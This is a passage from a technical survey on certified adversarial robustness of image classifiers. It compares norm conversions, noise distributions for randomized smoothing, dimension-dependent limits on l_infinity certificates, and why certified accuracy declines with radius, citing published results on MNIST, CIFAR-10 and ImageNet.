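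For classifiers built for l_infinity, converting an l_2 radius to an l_infinity radius can lose the full factor of √d, where d is the input dimension. The neuron that detects a white pixel by taking the maximum has an exact radius of 1/2 in all three norms. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, converting the neuron's l_2 radius would give an l_infinity radius of 0.018, which is 28 times too small.

On MNIST, interval-trained networks certify 93% to 94% of test digits at the usual l_infinity budget of 0.3. Some of these certificates cannot come from an l_2 certificate, which would need a radius of 8.4 to cover that budget. An attacker with an l_2 budget of 8.4 could completely erase a digit drawn with 70 white pixels on black, since √70 is about 8.37, and no classifier can be certifiably correct on a digit that the attacker can erase.

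For Gaussian smoothing, however, converting the l_2 radius to another norm loses nothing if we know only the vote share. The worst-case half-space can face in any direction, so for a given l_2 norm it makes no difference whether the attacker changes one pixel or all of them. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) proves that the best l_1 radius for Gaussian noise is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the same as the l_2 radius.

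Noise designed for l_1 gives much better l_1 certificates than Gaussian noise. At an l_1 radius of 2.0 on ImageNet, Yang and colleagues certify 42% of images with uniform noise. Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian networks certify 19% at an l_2 radius of 2.0, and therefore also at an l_1 radius of 2.0. Both used simple training on noisy images, and more elaborate training raises the figures to 48% for uniform noise and 28% for Gaussian noise.

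### Converted and direct certificates on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, an l_2 radius of 108/255 is almost equivalent to the common l_infinity budget of 2/255, so we can compare published results for the two norms.

| Network | Original certificate | l_infinity radius | Clean | Certified | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | l_infinity, 2/255 | 2/255 | 79.9% | 64.5% | No |
| AOL | l_2, 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 71.6% | 49.0% | No |
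| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | l_2, 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 81.5% | 45.9% | No |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | l_2, 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Generated images |
| SmoothAdv | l_2, 0.435 | 2/255 | 86.2% | 68.2% | Probably |

MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.7 percentage points higher than that of the largest LipNeXt, at a slightly larger l_infinity radius and without training on generated images. Its lead over the LipNeXt trained on the same data is 18.6 points. The training objective explains much of this lead, since Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for l_2 margins. LipNeXt's certificate at an l_2 radius of 108/255 covers a change of almost 108 grey levels to a single pixel value, while MTL-IBP's covers a change of at most 2. Converted to l_2, the MTL-IBP certificate has a radius of 2/255, 54 times smaller than LipNeXt's.

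In 2019 Salman and colleagues took the SmoothAdv network with the highest certified accuracy at an l_2 radius of 0.435 and converted its certificate to l_infinity. Its certified accuracy in l_infinity was higher than that of every network they compared it with, including a smoothed network by Carmon and colleagues (63.8%), an ensemble by Wong and Kolter (63.6%) and Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained network (50.0%). It is also higher than the 64.5% that MTL-IBP reached in 2026, although the smoothing certificate holds only with high probability.

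Extra data probably accounts for that lead, since Salman and colleagues chose the network from all those in their paper, including some trained with extra data. Their results without such data at radii 0.25 and 0.5 suggest about 62% at 0.435. Carlini and colleagues later certified 63.8% without outside data at radius 0.5, which converts to an l_infinity radius of 2.3/255. Converted smoothing certificates are therefore about as good as the best direct ones at this small l_infinity radius.

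On CIFAR-10, smoothed classifiers fall behind interval-trained networks at an l_infinity radius of 8/255. An l_2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to contain that l_infinity ball, and at 1.75 Salman and colleagues certified 24% of images, or 25% with extra data. Interval-trained networks certify about 35% at 8/255.

On ImageNet the conversion shrinks the radius much more, but smoothing can use far larger networks than interval training can. Salman and colleagues reported that their converted certificates improved on the previous best at 1/255 by 8.2 percentage points. The best smoothed network in Carlini and colleagues' compilation certifies 39.8% at an l_2 radius of 1.5, which converts to an l_infinity radius of 0.99/255. The best interval-trained networks certify about 14% at 1/255, on photographs shrunk to 64 × 64. The gap is wide, though the difference in image size makes the comparison rough.

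### One certificate for all norms

An attacker can use more than one norm. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, sought certificates that hold in every norm at once, with budgets chosen so that no ball contains another. For l_1 and l_infinity, the l_1 budget ε_1 must therefore lie between ε_∞ and d · ε_∞. When they attacked normally trained networks in both norms, none of the adversarial examples from the l_1 attack lay in the l_infinity ball, and none from the l_infinity attack lay in the l_1 ball, so protection against one attack is little evidence of protection against the other.

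Given certificates for both ε_1 and ε_∞, we can derive an l_2 radius in three ways, each better than the last.

1. Convert each certificate separately and take the larger result, which is the maximum of ε_∞ and ε_1/√d.
2. Use both certificates together. An adversarial change must lie outside both balls, so its largest entry is at least ε_∞ and its absolute entries add up to at least ε_1. The shortest such change has one entry of ε_∞ and spreads the rest evenly, which gives a radius of √(ε_∞² + (ε_1 − ε_∞)²/(d − 1)).
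3. If the classifier is linear, use the *convex hull* of the two balls, which also includes every point on a straight line between them. The inputs that a linear classifier assigns to one side of its boundary form a half-space. A half-space that contains both balls must contain their hull.

The convex hull of the certified l_1 and l_infinity balls contains an l_2 ball of radius at least √(ε_1 · ε_∞), whatever the dimension. Let s be the score of a linear classifier with weights w. The l_1 certificate means that s is at least ε_1 times the largest absolute weight, and the l_infinity certificate means that s is at least ε_∞ times the sum of the absolute weights. The sum of squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so ‖w‖_2² ≤ s²/(ε_1 · ε_∞). The l_2 radius s/‖w‖_2 is therefore at least √(ε_1 · ε_∞). Croce and Hein's exact formula gives a slightly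 larger radius when ε_1/ε_∞ is not a whole number.

| Basis for the l_2 radius | Four-pixel example (l_1 0.225, l_infinity 0.1) | CIFAR-10 (l_1 2, l_infinity 2/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversion | 0.113 | 0.0361 |
| Both balls together | 0.123 | 0.0368 |
| Convex hull | 0.157 | 0.125 |

The true l_2 radius in the four-pixel example is 0.18. On CIFAR-10, the convex hull of the l_1 and l_infinity balls gives an l_2 radius 3.4 times that of their union, and other choices of the l_1 and l_infinity radii can raise this factor to about 5.3.

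A ReLU network is linear only within one polytope, so Croce and Hein measure the distance from the input to the nearest face of its polytope or the nearest decision boundary, in both l_1 and l_infinity. These boundaries are all flat, so the hull argument applies to each. It does not apply to separate l_1 and l_infinity certificates from a general verifier, because the decision boundary can bend outside the polytope and may pass through the part of the hull that lies outside both balls.

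Their training method, MMR-Universal, adds a penalty whenever one of these boundaries is within a target distance of a training image in either norm. They ran existing verifiers on the first 1,000 test images and counted an image as certified only if the certificate held in l_1, l_2 and l_infinity.

| Dataset | Budgets (l_1, l_2, l_infinity) | Clean | Survived all attacks | Certified in all three norms |
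|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.4% | 56.5% | 47.1% |
| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

None of the other training methods tested certified more than 2% on CIFAR-10, although some of the networks trained with them withstood more attacks. One trained with Wong and Kolter's method for l_infinity withstood attacks in all three norms on 48.1% of images, but the verifiers could not certify any image in all three. MMR-Universal's advantage on CIFAR-10 is that its networks are easy to verify, but this comes with low clean accuracy.

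A single l_2 certificate of radius 2 would also cover all three CIFAR-10 budgets. Salman and colleagues certified 18% of images at that radius, or 19% with extra data. Training for the separate balls gave almost twice that certified accuracy. LipNeXt's l_2 certificate at 108/255 covers the l_2 budget and nearly all of the l_infinity budget, but it certifies an l_1 radius of only 0.42.

The leading deterministic results of 2026 still cover only one norm each. Hu and colleagues consider l_2, while Kaulen and colleagues test l_infinity and warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of perturbation.

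### Reading a comparison between papers

These checks prevent most mistakes when two papers report certified accuracy in different terms.

1. Put both radii on the 0-to-1 scale and write down the norm and the image size. If the network normalises its inputs, find out whether the radius applies before or after that step.
2. Treat a converted certified accuracy as a lower bound. If the converted method is ahead, it really does certify more at that budget. If it is behind, the conversion may be to blame. LipNeXt's 55.8% therefore does not show that it is less robust than MTL-IBP to l_infinity changes, because a direct l_infinity verifier might certify more of its predictions.
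3. Check which radius each network was trained for. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained each of their ImageNet networks with radii of up to 1.5 times the one at which they tested it. A low score at a radius far from the training target says little about the method.
4. Look at clean accuracy, extra data and the type of guarantee together. Wong and Kolter's ensemble certified 63.6% at 2/255, almost as much as MTL-IBP, but its clean accuracy was only 64.1%.
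5. Allow for the size of the test set. Many smoothing results on ImageNet use 500 images, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so a lead of one point means nothing.

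## Smoothing for other norms and the limit set by dimension

Gaussian noise certifies an l_2 ball because its density is the same in every direction. Other noise distributions certify balls in other norms, and the right one can more than double certified accuracy in l_1. In l_infinity, however, no noise distribution does much better than Gaussian noise, and the noise needed to certify a fixed radius grows with the size of the image.

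### Laplace and uniform noise for l_1

Laplace smoothing adds an independent random number z, with density proportional to e^(−|z|/λ), to each pixel value. Changing the input by δ multiplies the density of the noisy copies at any point by at most e^(‖δ‖₁/λ), so each class's share of the vote can grow by at most that factor.

Suppose that under Laplace noise of scale λ, the top class has 90% of the vote and a rival has the other 10%. Lecuyer and colleagues, who introduced this certificate, let the top share shrink and the rival's share grow by the same factor until they meet at 30%, which gives a radius of (λ/2)·ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.10λ. But a tie at 30% leaves 40% of the vote unassigned, which is impossible if there are only two classes. Teng and colleagues later proved the tight bound, in which the rival's share must grow from 10% to 50%, so the radius is λ·ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61λ. Laplace noise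 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has λ = 0.354, so the radii are 0.39 and 0.57.

Uniform smoothing adds a random number between −λ and λ to each pixel value. If an attacker changes one pixel value by t, the ranges of its noisy value before and after the change overlap except for a fraction t/(2λ). Changing several pixel values lowers the vote share by at most the sum of these fractions, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), so a class with vote share p_A keeps its majority within an l_1 radius of 2λ(p_A − 1/2). For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, λ is 0.866, and a 90% vote share gives a radius of 0.69.

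The next table compares l_1 radii for three kinds of noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Vote share | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| 99.9% | 2.20 | 1.55 | 0.86 |

Laplace noise is best when the vote is nearly unanimous, but uniform noise certifies more images because it does better when the noise is wide and the majority is modest. With a standard deviation of 2, certifying a radius of 2 requires 79% of the vote under uniform noise, 84% under Gaussian noise and 88% under Laplace noise. The shape of the noise seems to have little effect on the base classifier. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks on noise of several shapes and found that the vote share depended almost entirely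 on the standard deviation.

Yang and colleagues measured certified accuracy in l_1 for both kinds of noise. Stability training, shown in the last column, also penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and noisy images.

| Dataset and l_1 radius | Laplace | Uniform | Uniform with stability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 39% | 59% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, 4.0 | 3% | 18% | 28% |
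| ImageNet, 1.0 | 40% | 49% | 55% |
| ImageNet, 4.0 | 14% | 25% | 39% |

Uniform noise is a poor choice for other norms. Kumar and colleagues prove that its l_infinity radius is always below 2λ/d, where d is the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.5, this bound is 0.14/255. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation certifies a radius of 5.3/255 when the top class gets 99% of the vote.

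### Split noise and pixel ablation

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, replaced added noise with random splits. For λ of at least 0.5, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a split point s for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
2. If s is below 1, it cuts the brightness range into two intervals, from 0 to s and from s to 1. Replace the pixel value with the midpoint of the interval that contains it.
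3. If s is 1 or more, there is no cut, and the pixel value becomes 0.5.

A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.65 if the split is at 0.3, and 0.4 if the split is at 0.8. An attacker who raises the pixel from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the result only if the split falls between those two values, which has probability 0.1/(2λ). Adding these probabilities over all pixels gives the same radius as uniform noise, 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

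The sum is valid even if the splits depend on one another, so a single random number can set all of them. For example, each split can be a fixed offset for that pixel value plus the shared number, wrapping around to 0 at 2λ. An ordinary image file has only 256 brightness levels, so only finitely many split positions matter. With λ = 2 there are 1,020, and running one forward pass for each gives the exact vote share. The certificate is then deterministic, with no failure probability, and it covers every altered image that uses the same 256 levels. At this λ, a 90% vote gives an l_1 radius of 1.6.

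The l_0 "norm" counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much each one changes. Smoothing for it usually uses *ablation*, which hides all but k randomly chosen pixels from the base classifier. An attacker can influence only the votes in which at least one changed pixel is visible. On a 784-pixel MNIST digit with k = 40, nine changed pixels are all hidden in 62% of the votes, so they can alter at most 38%. A class with 90% of the votes would keep at least 52%, so its prediction is certified against nine changed pixels. Even a unanimous vote certifies only 13, because 14 changed pixels could alter more than half of the votes. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) lists this ceiling, which depends on k and not on the classifier, as a limitation of ablation certificates.

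### Matching the noise to the norm

Yang and colleagues derived certificates for many combinations of noise and norm. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the worst base classifier, as it does for Gaussian noise, but for most noise that classifier's decision region is not a half-space and is hard to measure. They use two methods to address this.

The *level-set method* divides the noise distribution into surfaces of equal density, computes how much of each surface lies in the worst-case region, and adds up the results. This produces a table that converts vote shares into radii. The radii are exact, but the method is practical only when the surfaces are simple, such as spheres or cubes.

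The *differential method* asks how fast a rival's vote share can grow as the input moves. Let v(p) be the highest possible growth rate, per unit of distance, when the rival has share p. The rival starts with at most 1 − p_A and needs one half, so the certified radius is at least

R = ∫ dp / v(p), from p = 1 − p_A to p = 1/2.

For uniform noise, v(p) is 1/(2λ) for every p, and the integral is 2λ(p_A − 1/2). For Laplace noise, v(p) is p/λ, and the integral is λ·ln(0.5/(1 − p_A)). Both integrals match the radii above. The method gives a valid radius for a wide range of noise distributions, though not always the largest one.

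Yang and colleagues also asked which shape of noise is best for a given norm. If the noise is spread evenly over a region of fixed volume, moving the input moves the region with it. The vote share can then change by at most the fraction of the region that leaves its old position. For a small move, this fraction is proportional to the length of the move times the area of the region's projection along the direction of the move. The best region keeps this product small for every move the attacker is allowed to make.

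If a square of area 1 has its sides parallel to the axes, moving it a small l_1 distance r puts at most a fraction r of its area outside its original position. Turning the square by 45 degrees makes a diamond that is √2 wide along each axis, so moving it a distance r along an axis puts a fraction of about 1.41r outside. The upright square therefore certifies an l_1 radius about 1.41 times as large as the diamond does, even though the l_1 ball is itself a diamond.

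The general answer is the *Wulff crystal*, which the physicist George Wulff proposed in 1901 as the shape of crystals that minimise their surface energy. To build it for l_1 or l_infinity, we add together the line segments from the centre of the norm's ball to each of its corners. The l_1 ball has corners only on the axes, so its crystal is a cube. The crystal for l_2 is a ball. The crystal for l_infinity is a diamond in two dimensions and a twelve-sided solid in three, but in the dimension of an image it is a polytope too complicated to sample from. A sphere approximates it to within a constant factor.

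The theorem guarantees the largest radius only for inputs where the top class barely wins the vote. This fits the first table, where uniform noise is best for narrow majorities and Laplace noise, whose surfaces of equal density are diamonds, is best for near-unanimous ones. The experiments agreed with the theory in all three norms. In l_1, uniform noise did best, and other cube-shaped noise at most matched it. In l_2, other spherical noise roughly matched Gaussian noise but did not beat it. In l_infinity, spherical noise beat both cube-shaped and diamond-shaped noise.

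### Why l_infinity needs so much noise

Converting a Gaussian l_2 certificate to l_infinity divides the radius by √d. Kumar and colleagues prove that better-shaped noise cannot remove this factor, as long as every pixel value receives independent noise from the same symmetric distribution. The proof for two classes uses a classifier that simply adds up all pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold:

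1. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d pixel values gives the sum a standard deviation of only σ√d, because most of the noise cancels.
2. Set the threshold so that the top class gets a share p_A of the vote. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, the threshold is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)) above the sum for the original image.
3. An attacker who adds ε to every pixel value raises the sum by εd, with no cancellation. Once εd exceeds the threshold distance, the other class wins the vote.
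4. The certified l_infinity radius is therefore at most σ/√(2(1 − p_A)d).

At a 99% vote, this limit is about three times the radius that Gaussian noise certifies. To certify a radius of 8/255 on an ImageNet photograph with such a vote, any noise of this kind needs a standard deviation of at least 1.7, and Gaussian noise needs 5.2. Both exceed the full range of pixel values, which is 0 to 1, so the noise drowns out each pixel.

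In other l_p norms with p above 2, the same argument gives a limit proportional to σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p). Several groups published related results at about the same time. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption that the noise is independent. Yang and colleagues also allowed the noise to vary with the input, and Wu and colleagues proved a bound on l_2 radii in 2021. Later work also cites a 2020 paper by Hayes for a proof of this limit.

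| Result | Noise it covers | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent, symmetric and identical in every pixel value | For fixed σ, the largest l_p radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) |
| Blum and colleagues | Any noise that certifies radius ε for every base classifier | In 99% of pixel values, the standard deviation grows at least in proportion to ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p) |
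| Yang and colleagues | Any noise, even if it varies with the input | The l_p radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) if distant inputs must stay distinguishable |
| Wu and colleagues | Continuous and symmetric about zero | The l_2 radius is below about 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a share p_A of the noise |

The first two results concern the amount of noise and do not show directly that classification must fail. Yang and colleagues address this by requiring the smoothing to be useful, meaning that for any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, some classifier can tell their noisy copies apart with a fixed advantage. Roughly, if changing one pixel value by 1 always has a noticeable effect on the noisy copies, then changing all d values by 1 has an effect about √d times as large, even though the l_infinity distance is still 1. A change of about 1/√d in every pixel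 value is then enough to flip a vote.

They describe this requirement as very mild, but in l_infinity it applies even to two images that differ in a single pixel value. An image classifier rarely has to tell such images apart. Photographs of different objects differ in many pixels, so smoothing may still work with more noise than the theorem allows.

For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, Wu and colleagues' bound on the l_2 radius is about 5σ for an image of any size. Nearly all the noise has a length close to σ√d, and the bound is proportional to this length divided by √d, so the two factors of √d cancel. The bound shrinks with d only if σ shrinks too, so it does not prove that l_2 certificates also shrink with dimension, although it is easy to misread that way.

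### Higher-resolution images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues had anticipated the concern about dimension. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can take twice the noise and stay as recognisable. The l_2 radius then doubles, while the l_infinity radius stays the same.

This argument makes the noise required in the ImageNet example seem more manageable. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels shrinks a photograph from 224 pixels wide to 32 and reduces noise of 5.2 to 0.75. That is heavy noise for a small image, but within the range researchers use on CIFAR-10. Averaging also never increases the l_infinity size of a change, so any l_infinity certificate for the small image holds for the large one.

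To test the argument, Kumar and colleagues first trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on images 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. At σ = 0.12, the vote shares rose enough with resolution to outweigh the growth in d, so the certified radius increased even in norms with p above 2. They then compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25. The median l_2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet, so the l_infinity radius was smaller there by a factor of nearly √49 = 7.

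They conclude that the limit applies in practice, because people use high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail. However, the comparison also changes the task from 10 classes to 1,000, so it does not isolate the effect of resolution. The two tests are compatible. If a small version of the image is enough to recognise the object, extra pixels do not reduce the l_infinity radius that can be certified. But averaging pixels removes fine detail along with the noise, so this does not hold when the label depends on that detail.

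### Certificates that use more information

The impossibility results apply only to certificates that depend solely on vote shares under one noise distribution. Extra measurements can rule out the worst-case base classifier.

*Higher-order certificates* also measure the gradient of the vote share, which shows how fast the share changes as the input moves. For a given vote share under Gaussian noise, a half-space has the steepest possible gradient. A smaller measured gradient shows that the base classifier is not a half-space, so the certified radius can be larger. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that the improvement is marginal in practice and takes many samples. An earlier method by Dvijotham and colleagues used many more statistics of the base classifier, and Yang and colleagues report that it takes 100 times as long as ordinary certification.

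Li and colleagues' own method, *double sampling*, also estimates the vote share under a second noise distribution, such as the same noise with long vectors removed or noise with a smaller variance. If nearly every short noise vector leaves the label unchanged, the region where the classifier keeps its label cannot be the half-space that the ordinary certificate has to assume. Solving an optimisation problem with both vote shares as constraints then gives the largest radius that can be certified from them.

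Li and colleagues prove that this can overcome the dimension limit under a strong assumption. If the base classifier makes no errors within a ball that holds a fixed share of the Gaussian noise, the certified l_2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. On ImageNet this bound would be 7.8σ, about twice the ceiling for ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples. The corresponding l_infinity radius would not depend on d.

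The assumption is hard to satisfy exactly. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, a ball that holds half of the noise has a radius of about 194. Around a plain mid-grey picture, that ball contains practically every possible image, so the classifier would have to give nearly all images the same label. Sampling cannot detect this because random noise almost never looks like another photograph. Sampling also cannot establish an error rate of exactly zero. In Li and colleagues' simulations, allowing for sampling error quickly suppressed the growth with √d.

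*Dual smoothing* takes a different approach. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split an image into two smaller ones by taking alternate pixels in a chequerboard pattern. Each half has its own noise and its own classifier, and the method adds up the two sets of vote shares. If the top class has shares p and q in the two halves, the certified radius is

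R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)).

When both shares equal p_A, this is √2 times the ordinary radius, because an attacker has to divide the change between the halves. But each classifier sees only half the pixels, so its vote share may be lower. For a linear classifier whose weights are equally strong in both halves, the two effects cancel and the radius is unchanged. Dual smoothing therefore helps only if half the pixels are almost as informative as all of them, which is often true of photographs. Even then, when the shares are equal, the radius grows by a factor of at most √2, regardless of image size.

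The table shows how certified accuracy in l_2 changed when each method replaced the ordinary certificate, with the ordinary result first.

| Method and training | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double sampling, Gaussian augmentation | 41.3% → 42.7% | 18.9% → 20.6% | 47.0% → 48.4% | 33.2% → 35.3% |
| Double sampling, consistency | 50.9% → 52.5% | 32.3% → 35.2% | 49.8% → 52.4% | 36.8% → 39.3% |
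| Dual smoothing, Gaussian augmentation | 42.4% → 50.2% | 22.2% → 24.7% | 48.4% → 52.0% | 38.0% → 38.4% |
| Dual smoothing, consistency | 57.2% → 59.2% | 36.3% → 38.6% | 54.0% → 58.4% | 42.2% → 44.1% |

Most of the gains are between one and four points. The double-sampling comparison uses samples fairly, splitting the usual 100,000 between the two distributions, but both columns use a modified Gaussian noise that suits double sampling. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary certificate does as well or slightly better with ordinary Gaussian noise and strong training. The dual-smoothing figures take the best of four noise levels, compared with two for the ordinary certificate, and the ImageNet test used only 500 images.

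Xia and colleagues report larger gains at radius 0.5 with a diffusion model as denoiser, from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.2% to 53.4% on ImageNet. However, they recombine the two noisy halves before denoising, so a change to one half can affect the classifier for the other, which their proof assumes cannot happen. They argue that an attack on the classifier has little influence on the denoiser, but this is not guaranteed. Without the assumption, the Gaussian theorem supports only 71% of each stated radius.

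Better denoisers and classifiers have improved smoothing on ImageNet at this radius more than these certificates have. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, reviewed attempts to improve smoothing and found that most require extra computation without solving the problem of dimension.

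## Why certified accuracy falls as the radius grows

Certified accuracy can never rise with the radius, because any input certified at radius 1.0 is also certified at radius 0.5. How steeply it falls depends on the classifier, the data and the certification method.

### Reading a curve

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images with three smoothed classifiers, each with a different noise level σ. Their accuracies are well below today's, but they show how certified accuracy changes with the radius.

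| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Best of the three | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

Each of the first three rows shows one classifier's certified accuracy as the radius grows, starting with its clean accuracy at radius 0. The drop between two columns is the share of images that are correctly classified with a certified radius between those two values. At σ = 1.0, for example, 6% of images have the right label but a radius below 0.5. At σ = 0.5, accuracy falls to half its starting value near radius 1.5, so the median radius of the correctly classified images is about 1.5. The sudden drops to zero occur because the number of noise samples limits the certified radius to about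 3.8σ.

In randomized smoothing, the certified radius for a given vote share is proportional to the noise level σ. More noise therefore allows certification at larger radii, but it also lowers accuracy at radius zero.

The last row is the *envelope* of the three curves, which gives the highest certified accuracy achievable at each radius when the noise level is chosen for that radius. No single classifier achieves all of these values. The one with 67% clean accuracy certifies nothing at radius 1.0, and the one that certifies 12% at radius 3.0 has a clean accuracy of 44%. Likewise, each point on a Pareto front for interval training is a different network.

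The 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 comes from the classifier with σ = 1.0, which has a clean accuracy of 44%. Sun and colleagues report matching figures for the same kind of training. The original paper's summary table mistakenly pairs the 19% with σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57%, but its detailed results show that the σ = 0.5 classifier certifies nothing at that radius.

### Correct images near the boundary

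Some correctly classified images always lie close to a decision boundary. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1.0 requires the correct class to receive 97.7% of the vote, and 20% of the images are classified correctly but fall short of that.

Loose certificates could explain part of the drop. Cohen and colleagues tested this by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier at distances beyond each image's certified radius R. They found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%, so for about half the images the true radius is less than twice the certified one. A perfect certificate would shift the accuracy curve to the right, but accuracy would still fall as the radius grows.

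### Information lost to noise

The base classifier receives only noisy copies of each input, so it cannot use any detail that the noise hides. This is one reason clean accuracy drops from 67% to 44% as σ rises from 0.25 to 1.0.

The drop also reflects how well the base classifier handles noise. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser and achieved a higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5 than the clean accuracy of any of the three classifiers in the table, so much of the information in the inputs must have survived the noise. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks at one noise level and smoothed them at another, certified accuracy fell, and training with too little noise lowered it more than training with too much.

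### Regions that shrink

Smoothing also moves the decision boundary. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2021) proves that smoothing shrinks a class's decision region if that region is bounded or narrow. For example, if a one-dimensional base classifier returns "dog" between −1 and 1 and "cat" everywhere else, smoothing shrinks the "dog" interval.

| Noise level σ | "Dog" region after smoothing | Vote for "dog" at 0 | Certified radius at 0 |
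|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 99.99% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 95.4% | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | −0.93 to 0.93 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| 1.4 | −0.48 to 0.48 | 52.5% | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | none | 49.5% | none |

More noise reduces the certified radius here even though the formula multiplies by σ, because the vote share falls faster than σ rises.

In d dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have a length close to σ√d. Smoothing therefore eliminates a ball-shaped decision region when σ√d exceeds roughly its radius. Since all valid images fit in a ball of radius √d/2, Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that a class whose region stays inside that ball cannot be certified at σ = 0.708 or above, whatever the image size. Yet networks trained with noise at σ = 1.0 do produce certificates, so their decision regions must extend far beyond the valid images, into the space where the noisy copies lie.

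Smoothing cuts off the tips of narrow class regions. Suppose a class occupies the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive. Only 25% of the noisy copies of a point at the corner land inside this region. Along the diagonal, the class reaches half the vote only at (0.545σ, 0.545σ), so the tip retreats in proportion to σ and the other class takes over the lost area. With two classes, this happens to any region that fits inside a cone narrower than a half-space.

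Some classes lose more accuracy than others. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise and measured accuracy for each of the ten classes. In the fourth column, misclassified images count as having a radius of zero.

| Noise level σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean radius, all images | Mean radius, correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
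| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.0 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |

Noise lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. In one comparison, accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.0, where accuracy on ships was still 68%. The disparity is extreme in networks trained without noise. At σ = 0.5, one such CIFAR-10 network labelled 98% of one class correctly but misclassified every image in more than three quarters of the classes.

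Shrinkage probably does not explain the whole gap. Even without smoothing, some classes are harder than others, and the ordinary network's accuracy ranged from 78% to 96%. Noise may also hide the features of some animals more than it hides the outline of a ship. Training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one narrowed the gap from 27 to 20 points at σ = 0.12, but only from 51 to 46 at σ = 1.0. With fifty copies, the gap widened again at σ = 1.0, and accuracy on one class dropped to zero at σ = 0.5.

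### What tight bounds cost

Deterministic methods add no noise, but the network must be constrained so that a verifier can bound its outputs. The table shows where De Palma's distilled CIFAR-10 networks lose accuracy by dividing the test images into four groups for each l_infinity budget.

| Outcome | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any attack | 18.4% | 44.8% |
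| Correct, but an attack succeeds | about 11% | 18.8% |
| Attacks fail, but the verifier cannot certify | about 6% | 1.3% |
| Certified | 64.4% | 35.1% |

Certified accuracy falls by 29 percentage points between the two perturbation budgets, and errors on unperturbed images rise by 26 points. Most of the decline in certified accuracy therefore comes from training the network for the larger budget, since these errors occur without any attack or verification.

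Clean accuracy fell less with adversarial training, by only 12 points between the same two budgets in Mao and colleagues' comparison on a smaller network. Adversarial training does not need tight bounds, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

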